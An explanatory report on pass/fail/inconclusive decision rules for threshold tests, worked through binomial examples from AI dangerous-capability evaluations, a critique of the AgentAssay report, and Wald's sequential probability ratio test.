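# Pass, fail or inconclusive: three-outcome decision rules for threshold tests

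## Why does a threshold test need a third answer?

A threshold test checks whether a quantity is below or above a fixed limit. Manufacturers use such tests to approve production processes, and AI developers use them to judge whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. The usual rule allows two verdicts, pass and fail. A three-outcome rule adds "inconclusive" for results that are too close to the limit, or based on too few trials, to support either verdict. In this report, a pass means the data show that the quantity is below the limit, and a fail means they show that it is above.

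The case for the third verdict is mostly arithmetic, and a single example can carry it.

### The running example

A developer wants to know how often a model completes one kind of dangerous task. The developer runs 200 independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in any other, and counts the successes. The threshold is a success rate of 10%.

To set such a number, developers start from a threat and work out which capability an attacker would most need from the model. They then turn that capability into tasks and choose the success rate at which they would call it dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this process. Whether 10% is the right limit, rather than 2% or 30%, is a separate question about harm, and the example takes the number as given.

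The *true rate* is the share of trials in which the model would succeed if the trials went on forever. Nobody can observe it, so the developer has to rely on the *observed rate*, which is the number of successes divided by 200. *Sampling error* is the difference between the two that arises by chance because the test is finite. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the expected count is 20 successes, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2. About 71% of such tests would produce between 16 and 24 successes, so the same model could easily score 8% one week and 12% the next.

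The true rate also depends on how the model is tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure (the prompts and tools that testers use to draw out the behaviour), the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. So a verdict in the running example applies to the model as tested, and running more trials does not fix weak prompting.

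A *false pass* is a pass when the true rate is at or above the threshold, and a *false fail* is a fail when the true rate is at or below it. Both errors are harmful. According to Gekker and colleagues, an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to risky decisions, while an overly strict one needlessly limits development or deployment and may leave people distrusting the evaluation by the time a real risk appears.

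### What two verdicts cannot do

The simplest rule compares the observed rate with the threshold. With 200 trials and a 10% limit, fewer than 20 successes is a pass and 20 or more is a fail. The binomial distribution gives the chance of a pass for any true rate, here for tests of 200 and 2,000 trials with that limit.

| True rate | Chance of a pass, 200 trials | Chance of a pass, 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
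| 5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 9.5% | 56% | 77% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 10.5% | 37% | 22% |
| 12% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

A pass/fail rule works well when the true value is far from the threshold. When the true value is at the threshold, the chance of a pass is close to 50%, and collecting ten times as much data only moves it closer to 50%.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved a general version of this for manufacturing, where approval requires an estimated quality index to reach a fixed minimum. High values are good there, so the direction is the reverse of the one used here. If the true index equals the minimum, the probability of approval tends to one half as the sample grows. In the terms of the running example, with threshold $L$, true rate $p$ and $n$ trials, the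 same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{pass}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(L-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At $p = L$ the numerator is zero for every $n$, and $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. Anywhere else, $\sqrt{n}$ multiplies the distance from the threshold, which is why more trials do help there. Take the true rates at which the chance of a pass lies between 10% and 90%, so that the verdict is still seriously in doubt. With 200 trials they run from about 7.3% to 12.7%, and with 2,000 trials from about 9.1% to 10.9%. The width of this region shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$: halving it takes four times as many trials, and no finite number of trials brings it to zero.

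A true rate of exactly 10% hardly ever occurs, but the doubt extends over a range of rates around 10%, and rates in that range do occur. Jiang and Yang found near-threshold cases to be common among 880 manufacturing dimensions. They suggest that firms may tune a process to balance yield against quality, which can leave it near the limit. AI models can end up near a threshold for a different reason. Capabilities tend to rise from one model to the next, so a developer that keeps testing should expect some model to be close to the threshold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet "sufficiently far below" one of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but added that future models would soon be near that threshold or cross it.

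Moving the cut-off does not solve the problem either. At a true rate of exactly 10%, every pass is a false pass and every fail is a false fail. A two-outcome rule always returns one or the other, so at that point

$$P(\text{false pass}) + P(\text{false fail}) = 1$$

and at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more. A developer can demand so low a count that only 5% of models at the threshold would pass. It will then fail the other 95%, and it will fail nearly as large a share of models at 9.9%, which are under the limit. This holds for every sample size and every cut-off.

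With a third verdict, the probabilities of pass, fail and inconclusive add up to 1. For a model exactly on the threshold, pass and fail are both mistakes and "inconclusive" is not. The test can now limit each mistake to 5% and return "inconclusive" the other 90% of the time.

### Confidence bounds

To judge whether a result supports a definitive verdict, the developer can compute a *confidence bound*, which shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. The method for computing a 95% upper bound gives a value at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, and the method for a 95% lower bound gives a value at or below it in at least 95%. The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, not the probability that the true rate lies on the stated side of the bound in this one.

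Suppose the model succeeds in 16 of the 200 trials, an observed rate of 8%. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, takes as the upper bound the true rate $u$ at which a count of 16 or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{16}\binom{200}{k}u^k(1-u)^{200-k}=0.05$$

The solution, about 11.9%, is the upper bound. The same calculation for counts of 16 or more gives a lower bound of about 5.1%. With an observed rate of 8%, the true rate could therefore be above or below the 10% threshold, but the two-outcome rule would have passed this model without any indication of that uncertainty.

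The choice of interval method matters, particularly in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) says the Clopper–Pearson method guarantees coverage but often gives wider intervals than necessary. Some familiar methods lack that guarantee. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, for yes-or-no outcomes with 15 items, the standard t-interval contained the true value in only 72% of tests, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval, which, like Clopper–Pearson, is designed for proportions. In a threshold test, an upper bound that is too low turns inconclusive results into passes.

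### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Three possible results of the 200 trials, each with its 95% bounds, look like this:

| Successes | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Position of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 2.0% | 7.1% | shown to be below 10% |
| 16 | 8% | 5.1% | 11.9% | shown to be neither |
| 30 | 15% | 11.0% | 19.8% | shown to be above 10% |

Results of 8 successes and 16 successes are both "not shown to be above" the threshold, because that phrase covers every outcome except a fail. A reader who takes it to mean "shown to be below" counts every inconclusive result as a pass.

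Significance tests make this mistake easy. To test whether the rate exceeds 10%, the tester assumes that it does not, and calls the result significant if a count at least as high as the one observed would then have a low probability, by convention less than 5%. A non-significant result means only that the test has not shown the rate to be above 10%. A safe model can produce that result, and so can a dangerous model if the test is small.

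For decades, medical researchers have mistaken non-significant results for evidence of no effect, usually when comparing two treatments. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. That gave the trial a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about, if it existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A more consequential case concerns drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had shown a significant effect, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant trials for the long delay in recognising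 the treatment's value. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) found that misinterpretation of non-significant results was still common.

AI tests can be much smaller than 200 trials. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from 2024, set a warning indicator for autonomous replication (a model's ability to gather resources and keep itself running without human help) of a pass rate of at least 10% on at least half of the tasks. On some tasks the testers ran fewer than ten trials. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 10% fails ten trials in a row about 35% of the time, and after ten straight failures the 95% upper bound is still 26%. It takes 29 straight failures to bring that bound below 10%, so the counts alone could not justify concluding that the model's pass rate on those tasks was below 10%. Anthropic also had other evidence that may well have justified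 it, since testers cut trials short where the model repeatedly made no meaningful progress, and some of the tasks were easier versions of the originals.

A criterion's wording can also hide the problem. In 2025, the AI company xAI adopted a criterion of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" for the share of such queries that its model answers, as quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This could mean either the observed rate or the true rate. An observed rate below 5% is easy to check but may show little, while a claim about the true rate needs an upper bound. xAI's June 2026 framework describes acceptance criteria with "a margin of security" and a final judgement on all the available evidence (xAI, 2026).

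A clean result is still evidence, as Kaur argues at length, but its strength depends on the number of trials and on how low the limit is. If the rate to rule out is 1%, requiring 299 prompts without a harmful answer keeps the chance of false certification under 5%. But 520 clean prompts barely distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one half as high, because they multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. In the running example, 200 trials without a success would be enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold, because a model at the threshold would produce that result less than once in a billion tests.

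A rule with only two verdicts, which passes a model if the upper bound lies below 10% and fails it otherwise, keeps false passes rare. But with 200 trials, it would fail a model with a true rate of 8% about 82% of the time. It would also give the same verdict to models that have demonstrated a dangerous success rate and models that nobody has tested enough, even though more trials would resolve only the lack of testing.

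### What the third verdict leaves to decide

Someone still has to choose how wide to make the inconclusive band, the range of observed results for which the rule returns "inconclusive". With a fixed number of trials, narrowing the band leaves fewer tests without an answer but produces more wrong verdicts. The error rates that the developer or regulator will tolerate determine the exact cut-offs for 200 trials.

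Someone also has to decide what happens after an inconclusive result, and this decision affects how people test. Suppose a developer may release a model after an inconclusive result. With 200 trials and 95% bounds, a model with a true rate of 20%, twice the limit, would fail the test about 99% of the time. With ten trials, the same model would get an inconclusive result about 88% of the time, so the developer gains by testing less. If the developer must instead hold the model back until it passes, running only ten trials doesn't help, because the model would not pass the test even if it failed at the task all ten times. Anthropic faced an inconclusive result in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution. In a passage reproduced by Longterm Wiki, it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold and could not clearly rule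 it out.

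## How is a pass, fail or inconclusive rule built?

A three-outcome rule consists of two one-sided tests on the same data. The model passes if the data rule out a true rate at or above the threshold, and fails if they rule out a true rate at or below it. If they rule out neither, the result is inconclusive.

Rice and Krakauer (2022), in *Three-Decision Methods*, trace three-outcome tests to papers from the early 1950s, one of which suggested reserving judgement whenever a standard test was non-significant. The statistician John Tukey later called this kind of test a "sensible formulation", though most textbooks still teach the two-outcome version.

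### Two tests at one threshold

Take the pass test first, with 200 trials and a 10% limit. Of all the true rates at or above the limit, 10% itself is the likeliest to produce a low count. A cut-off that keeps false passes to 5% at that rate therefore keeps them to 5% at every higher rate too. A model at exactly 10% scores 12 or fewer successes 3.2% of the time and 13 or fewer 5.7% of the time, so 12 is the highest count that can earn a pass. The fail test works the same way from the other side. In symbols, if $X$ is the number of successes, $L$ the threshold, and $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_F$ the tolerated rates of false passes and false fails, the cut-offs are

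$$c_P=\max\{c: P(X\le c\mid L)\le\alpha_P\},\qquad c_F=\min\{c: P(X\ge c\mid L)\le\alpha_F\}$$

The exact confidence bounds give the same answer, because the upper bound falls below 10% at just those counts where the pass test succeeds. These are the counts on either side of each cut-off:

| Successes | Chance of a count this extreme at a true rate of 10% | 95% bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
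| 12 | 3.2% (12 or fewer) | upper 9.5% | pass |
| 13 | 5.7% (13 or fewer) | upper 10.1% | inconclusive |
| 27 | 6.7% (27 or more) | lower 9.7% | inconclusive |
| 28 | 4.3% (28 or more) | lower 10.1% | fail |

A model passes if its observed rate is 6% or less and fails if the rate is 14% or more. Rates from 6.5% to 13.5% are inconclusive.

The pass and fail tests have separate cut-offs, so the developer can set a different error level for each. If a regulator will tolerate false passes only 1% of the time but false fails 10% of the time, the pass cut-off drops to 10 successes and the fail cut-off to 27. With the lower pass cut-off, a safe model with a true rate of 5% would pass 58% of the time, compared with 80% under the original rule.

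The two tests can each be run at 5% without halving the levels, as people often do to keep the chance of any error at 5% overall, because only one kind of error is possible unless the true rate is exactly 10%. If the true rate is 8%, a pass is correct and the only possible error is a false fail, while at 12% the only possible error is a false pass. *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* describes the same feature of paired directional hypotheses, where only one of the two can be false and no reasonable test rejects both. If the true rate is exactly 10%, either definitive verdict is an error, so the two chances add up, to 7.5% in the example and to 10% at most.

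*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) explains that a pair of one-sided tests at level $\alpha$ corresponds to a central interval with confidence $1-2\alpha$, so two tests at 5% need a 90% interval. Most software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, so it is easy to halve the levels by accident. With that interval, the model in the running example would need 11 or fewer successes to pass and 30 or more to fail.

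Coscrato, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously*, studied "agnostic" tests, which can accept a hypothesis, reject it or remain undecided. If the hypothesis is that the true value is at or below a limit, accepting it is a pass. They proved that, under certain conditions, the rule with two cut-offs gives a correct definitive verdict at least as often as any other rule with the same two error limits, whatever the true value is. They also found that if the tolerated error rates are so high that the two cut-offs cross, an ordinary two-outcome test already stays within those rates, so the third verdict is unnecessary.

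Their theorem assumes a continuous measurement, but success counts are whole numbers, so a shortcut in the same paper can pass a model too easily. The shortcut uses a single p-value, which is the chance that a model at the limit would score at least as high as the observed count. The tester fails the model if the p-value is below 5% and passes it if the p-value is 95% or more. With 13 successes out of 200, the p-value is 96.8%, so the shortcut gives a pass. But a model at the limit would score 13 or fewer 5.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% intended for a pass. With counts, the tester should calculate the two tail probabilities separately.

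### How often the rule gives each verdict

The operating characteristic is the probability of each verdict at a given true rate. For the rule above, the binomial distribution gives:

| True rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.6% | 20.4% | under 0.1% |
| 8% | 18.2% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| 12% | 0.4% | 77.7% | 22.0% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 1.1% | 98.9% |

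The simple rule, which compares the observed rate with 10%, would pass a model with a true rate of 12% about 16% of the time. The three-outcome rule would pass it about once in 280 tests. But under the three-outcome rule, most tests of a model with a true rate of 8% or 12% are inconclusive, as are one in five tests of a model at 5%, half the limit.

More trials would improve every row except the middle one. At the threshold, each test has at most its own error level as its chance of succeeding, and the two cannot succeed together. So

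$$P(\text{inconclusive}\mid p=L)=1-P(\text{pass}\mid L)-P(\text{fail}\mid L)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha_P-\alpha_F=0.90$$

This inequality does not depend on the number of trials, so a developer who runs a million trials on a model whose true rate is exactly 10% will still get an inconclusive result at least 90% of the time. More trials narrow the range of true rates around 10% that mostly produce inconclusive results, and the number needed depends on how narrow the developer wants that range to be. A rule that returned pass or fail more often at the threshold would break one of its two error limits.

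*Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019) counts an undecided result as a third type of error, but one the tester can recognize, unlike a false pass, which looks the same as a correct pass.

### The share of verdicts that are wrong

The 5% levels limit how often a model with a given true rate gets the wrong verdict. They do not limit the share of passes that are false, although a reader of a passed test might well assume that they do. That share also depends on which models people test. If a fraction $w_i$ of the tested models has true rate $p_i$, then

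$$\text{false share of passes}=\frac{\sum_{p_i\ge L} w_i\,P(\text{pass}\mid p_i)}{\sum_{i} w_i\,P(\text{pass}\mid p_i)}$$

If 90% of the tested models have a true rate of 5% and the rest have a rate of 12%, about one pass in 2,000 is false. If instead half the models are at 9.5% and half at 10.5%, the former pass 5.2% of the time and the latter 1.9%, so 27% of passes are false under the same rule and error levels. Passes and fails are both rare in this second case, and about 26% of the fails are false as well. Capability tests may drift towards the second case, since successive models tend to approach a threshold from below.

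Rice and Krakauer discuss a related measure, the share of definitive verdicts that are wrong at a given true value. They call a test "futile" when that share is so high that the tester would do better to ignore the data and never give a verdict. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level is futile whenever its power, the chance of a significant result, is below 12%. In the running example, a model at 9.5% gets a definitive verdict in 7.7% of tests, and about a third of those verdicts are wrong.

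To control the share of passes that are false, the tester has to make an assumption about the models being tested. A Bayesian rule makes this assumption explicit as a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the test. The tester updates the prior with the results and passes the model if the updated probability of a true rate at or above 10% is less than 5%. If the prior matches the true rates of the models that are tested, fewer than 5% of passes are false over the long run. Such a match is hard to ensure because nobody knows the true rates of future models.

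The Bayesian version also bases the error levels on how bad each outcome is. If a false pass has a loss of $C$ and an inconclusive result has a loss of $c$, passing the model has a lower expected loss than withholding a verdict when the probability of a false pass is below $c/C$. Rice and Krakauer derive this for the case where both wrong verdicts have the same loss. Setting both levels at 5% means treating a wrong verdict as 20 times as bad as an inconclusive result. A regulator who considers a false pass 100 times as bad should set the false-pass level at 1%.

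### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian versions

The choice of interval method changes the cut-offs slightly. The Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation with the variance calculated at the threshold, so a model passes when

$$\frac{L-\hat p}{\sqrt{L(1-L)/n}}>1.645$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of trials. With 200 trials this means a count below 13.02, and 13 just qualifies. The Bayesian versions below use two common priors. The uniform prior treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near the two ends. All four rows aim at 5% on each side.

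| Method | Pass | Fail | False passes at 10% | False fails at 10% | Inconclusive at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 12 or fewer | 28 or more | 3.2% | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Wilson | 13 or fewer | 27 or more | 5.7% | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 12 or fewer | 27 or more | 3.2% | 6.7% | 90.1% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 13 or fewer | 28 or more | 5.7% | 4.3% | 90.0% |

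With 200 trials the methods disagree about two counts, 13 and 27. Only the exact method keeps both errors within 5%.

The gap is larger in small tests. Suppose the developer plans a short test and passes the model only if it never succeeds at the task. The exact method requires 29 trials, and a model at the limit would pass 4.7% of the time. Wilson requires 25 trials, and such a model would pass 7.2% of the time. The Jeffreys version requires 18, which raises the false-pass rate to 15%, three times the intended level.

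Statisticians who write about AI evaluations mostly recommend methods less cautious than the exact interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* favours Wilson or Bayesian intervals. It cites a result that the exact interval is equivalent to a Bayesian one with the uniform prior removed, and presents including the prior as a way to correct the exact interval's excess width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that Jeffreys and Wilson intervals scored best on simulated yes-or-no data, and chose Wilson because of its software support. The score combines coverage with width, and the paper warns that such a score can hide poor coverage in the worst cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) examined those cases. Coverage of the 95% Wilson interval was usually within 2.5 percentage points of its target,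 but fell to 89% with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. By symmetry, coverage is the same at a true rate of 5%. The exact interval almost always covered the true value at least 95% of the time, and the paper considers its extra width modest.

This advice is reasonable for estimating a rate, where a narrower interval is more useful and errors at the two ends can offset each other. But a threshold verdict depends on only one end of the interval. When false passes are the main worry, the exact method seems the better default. In the running example, it widens the inconclusive range by one count on each side.

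### A published rule: AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author technical report with accompanying software, applies a three-outcome rule to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. The rule is used to check that an agent still works after a change to its prompt, tools or underlying model. A higher success rate is better, so the pass and fail directions are the reverse of those used so far. The software computes a two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the agent's success rate. The agent passes if the lower end is at or above a required minimum and fails if the upper end is below that minimum. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

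Bhardwaj illustrates the rule with an agent that succeeds in 90% of trials when the minimum is 85%. The reported interval runs from 0.789 to 0.958 after 50 trials and from 0.826 to 0.946 after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials it runs from 0.853 to 0.935, and the agent passes. The same observed rate can therefore support a verdict in a large test but not in a small one. However, the pass is narrower than reported, because Bhardwaj's own formula gives a lower end of 0.8506 at 200 trials, not 0.853. The exact interval has a lower end of 0.8498, so with that method the result would still be inconclusive.

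Bhardwaj claims that the chance of each wrong verdict is at most 5%, but proves the bound on false passes for the exact interval, not the Wilson interval, and then notes that Wilson's coverage is similar. A two-sided interval leaves some slack, since each side nominally gets only 2.5%, but this is not always enough. If an agent must succeed 99% of the time and is given 17 trials, a single failure brings the upper end of the Wilson interval to 0.9895, which is below 0.99, so the agent fails the test. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% has at least one failure in 17 trials 15.7% of the time, about three times the promised limit. Developers who test for dangerous behaviour with a limit of 1% would face the same problem, since one bad answer in 17 would be enough for a fail.

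### Combining verdicts over several tests

Developers rarely test a single task. AgentAssay combines the verdicts on a suite of tests with a simple ordering: the suite fails if any test fails, passes only if every test passes, and is inconclusive otherwise. The same rule suits dangerous capabilities when exceeding the limit on any one task would be enough to cause concern. (From here on, a pass again means a rate below the limit.)

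The false-pass level needs no correction, however many tests the suite contains. A suite passes falsely when every task passes even though at least one has a true rate at or above its limit. That task has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the whole suite also has at most a 5% chance. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. Dobson and Murphy (2022), in *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests*, contrast it with a set of five outlier tests, where each must run at 1% to keep the overall risk at 5%.

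False fails accumulate across tasks, because one is enough to fail the suite. Suppose a suite has ten tasks, with 200 independent trials each, and the model's true rate is just below 10% on all of them. Each task has a 4.3% chance of a false fail, so the suite has a 36% chance of at least one. Bhardwaj corrects for multiple tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets the strictest significance level for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. With ten tasks, the first fail would have to meet a level of 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the cut-off from 28 successes to 33. A task with a true rate of 20% would still reach that cut-off 91% of the time. Passes don't need the correction, and applying it to them would make them harder to earn.

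Passes become scarce in a large suite. A model with a true rate of 5% on each of ten tasks passes each one 80% of the time but passes all ten only 10% of the time. Nearly all the remaining results are inconclusive. *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* (2019) found the same tension between requiring a treatment to be superior on all outcomes and requiring it to be superior on any one. The "any" rule needs a stricter standard of evidence for each outcome, and the "all" rule typically needs the largest sample. A capability suite uses both rules, because a fail on any task fails the suite and a pass requires passing every task. The paper also describes a compensatory rule, which lets a good result on one outcome make up for a poor one on another. That rule would suit dangerous capabilities poorly, because a low success rate at one attack does not make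 another attack any safer.

### AgentAssay's regression rule and claimed savings

AgentAssay has a second rule for comparing a new version of an agent with the old one. The new version fails if its success rate is significantly lower *and* the observed drop is at least $\delta$, the smallest drop the tester cares about. It passes if the difference is not significant and the test was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a drop of $\delta$. All other results are inconclusive.

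When the true drop is exactly $\delta$, this rule has about a 50% chance of returning a fail for any number of trials, because sampling error makes the observed drop smaller than $\delta$ about half the time. Bhardwaj says that with enough trials the rule detects such a drop with probability at least $1-\beta$, which is 90% in the report's examples. In the appendix, Bhardwaj acknowledges that the second condition holds with probability of only about one half, but then argues that both conditions hold together with probability above 90%. This is impossible, because two events can never occur together more often than the rarer one occurs alone.

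If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80% and $\delta$ is set at 10 percentage points, the report's formula gives 215 trials of each version. With that many trials, the new version would fail about 50% of the time, pass about 10% and get an inconclusive result about 40%. The drop would have to be nearly 15 points to be caught in 90% of tests. The detection rate is this low because the tester compares an observed value directly with a limit, which is also why two-outcome rules are unreliable near a threshold. If the tester removed the second condition and relied on significance alone, the claimed 90% would be roughly right, but large tests would also fail agents for trivially small drops.

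The report's trial counts have problems as well. In one example, the minimum success rate is 90%, the drop to detect is 10 points, and the error levels are 5% and 10%. Bhardwaj says that a test of fixed size needs about 109 trials, and cites a formula that in fact gives

$$\frac{(1.960+1.282)^2\times 2\times 0.9\times 0.1}{0.1^2}\approx 190$$

A different formula does give 109 trials. It is for a one-sided test against a fixed limit, with the variance taken at a success rate of 85%. That formula suits the problem better, but it is not the one in the report. Bhardwaj then compares the 109 trials with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and reports that it takes an average of 52 trials for a sound agent and 34 for a degraded one. The report's formulas give about 54 in both cases, so the saving for the degraded agent is closer to 50% than to the stated 69%.

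The experiments cover five models, three kinds of task and 7,605 trials, at a total cost of $227. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78% with the same error guarantees, and that the full system saved 100%. In the comparison of methods, however, every trial succeeded. No agent was below the minimum, so no false pass could occur, and the experiment could not test whether the guarantees held. The sequential test always stopped after 22 trials, as expected when no trial fails, but an agent close to its minimum would need more.

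The 100% saving comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. That works for some checks, but Bhardwaj notes that testing a new version for a drop in success requires new runs. The report's "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise how an agent carried out a task, reportedly detected 86% of changes that success rates missed. Bhardwaj had not yet run the planned experiments with deliberately degraded agents, so it is unknown how many of those detections were false alarms.

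## What does an indifference zone add?

An indifference zone is a range of true rates around the threshold within which the tester will accept either a pass or a fail. In the running example, a developer might set it at 5% to 15%. Models with a true rate of 5% or less should pass and models at 15% or more should fail, but either verdict is acceptable for a model at 8% or 12%. The developer chooses the two edges before testing and runs enough trials to make errors rare at or beyond them.

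The indifference zone is a range of true rates, while the inconclusive band is a range of observed rates. They are easy to confuse because both extend to either side of the threshold. Under the 200-trial rule from the previous section, the band runs from 6.5% to 13.5%. With 2,000 trials it would shrink to roughly 9% to 11%. A zone of 5% to 15% stays the same for any number of trials, because it depends only on which errors matter to the developer.

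A rule can have either one without the other. The 200-trial rule has a band but no zone, since its cut-offs of 12 and 28 successes follow from the threshold and the two error levels alone. A two-outcome rule can have a zone but no band. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of failing a model at 5%, and at most a 5% chance of passing a model at 15%. The normal approximation gives the number of trials:

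$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}+1.645\sqrt{0.15\times0.85}}{0.15-0.05}\right)^2\approx 90$$

Exact binomial probabilities put it at 93, with a pass for 8 successes or fewer and a fail for 9 or more.

| True rate | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 41% | 59% |
| 12% | 20% | 80% |
| 15% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

This rule needs fewer than half as many trials as the 200-trial rule and always returns a pass or fail. This is possible because it does not limit the error rate for models between 5% and 15%. One in five models at 12% would pass, although 12% is above the threshold.

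### Wald's three zones

The idea comes from factory inspection. An inspector wants to accept good batches of goods and reject bad ones, but has little reason to care whether a middling batch is accepted or rejected. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore divided the possible true defect rates into a zone of preference for acceptance, a zone of preference for rejection and, between them, a zone of indifference.

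Wald worked on the problem in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) lists Milton Friedman, Harold Hotelling and Leonard Savage among the other members, with W. Allen Wallis as director of research. According to Coleman (*A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*), a question that Friedman and Wallis encountered there led Wald to develop sequential analysis, the theory of tests that can stop early. The government restricted the work during the war, and Wald made it public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

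The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes a precursor, the double sampling schemes that Dodge and Romig began developing in 1929. The inspector draws a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. These schemes already had a third outcome, but it was temporary because the second sample always led to a pass or fail.

The term "indifference" can be misleading. The online simulation *Make Decisions with Sequential Observations* gives the example of a teacher who will conclude that a student can solve quadratic equations if the student succeeds at least 97% of the time, and that the student cannot if the success rate is 80% or less. It describes the gap as the range where the teacher is "sitting on the fence" and unwilling to choose either conclusion. Indifference in Wald's sense is close to the opposite, because the tester would be content with either verdict, and Wald's test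 returns one of them. If the tester is unwilling to choose, the rule must be able to return "inconclusive".

In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer applied the zone to a different problem, selecting the best of several populations, such as the crop variety with the highest average yield. The tester names the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta^*$, and a probability $P^*$, then takes a sample of the same size from each population and selects the one with the highest sample average. The samples are large enough that this choice is correct with probability at least $P^*$ whenever the best population's mean exceeds the runner-up's by $\delta^*$ or more. With two normal populations that have the same known standard deviation $\sigma$, and $P^*$ at 95%, each sample needs $2(1.645\,\sigma/\delta^*)^2$ observations, or 22 if $\delta^*$ is half a standard deviation. If the two means differ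 by less than $\delta^*$, the tester may well select the worse population, but loses less than $\delta^*$ by doing so. Indifference is easy to justify here because the loss shrinks along with the difference, which is not always true of a safety threshold.

### Deriving Wald's test

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* compares how well the two edges of the zone explain the data. After $n$ trials with $k$ successes, the likelihood ratio is the probability of those results at a true rate of 15%, divided by their probability at 5%:

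$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{0.15}{0.05}\right)^k\left(\frac{0.85}{0.95}\right)^{n-k}$$

The tester updates the ratio after every trial. Each success multiplies it by 3 and each failure by about 0.895, so roughly ten failures cancel one success. The model fails if the ratio reaches an upper boundary $A$ and passes if it drops to a lower boundary $B$. Otherwise, the tester runs another trial.

The boundaries follow from the error rates. Every sequence of results that ends in a fail is at least $A$ times as likely at 15% as at 5%. Adding up all such sequences gives

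$$P(\text{fail}\mid 15\%)\ \ge\ A\cdot P(\text{fail}\mid 5\%)$$

and the same argument for sequences that end in a pass gives

$$P(\text{pass}\mid 15\%)\ \le\ B\cdot P(\text{pass}\mid 5\%)$$

Let $\alpha$ be the tolerated chance of failing a model at 5%, and $\beta$ the tolerated chance of passing a model at 15%. Wald set

$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates set to 5%, $A$ is 19 and $B$ is 1/19. These boundaries are slightly approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. The inequalities still guarantee that neither error rate exceeds 5.3% and that the two add up to at most 10%. In this example, the actual error rates are about 3.5% for failing a model whose true rate is 5% and just under 5% for passing one whose true rate is 15%.

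Taking logarithms turns the boundaries into two parallel lines. The model passes when $k\le -2.43+0.092n$ and fails when $k\ge 2.43+0.092n$, which a tester can write out in advance:

| Successes so far | Pass if the test reaches | Fail if this count comes by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | trial 27 | – |
| 1 | trial 38 | – |
| 2 | trial 49 | – |
| 3 | trial 60 | trial 6 |
| 4 | trial 70 | trial 17 |
| 5 | trial 81 | trial 27 |

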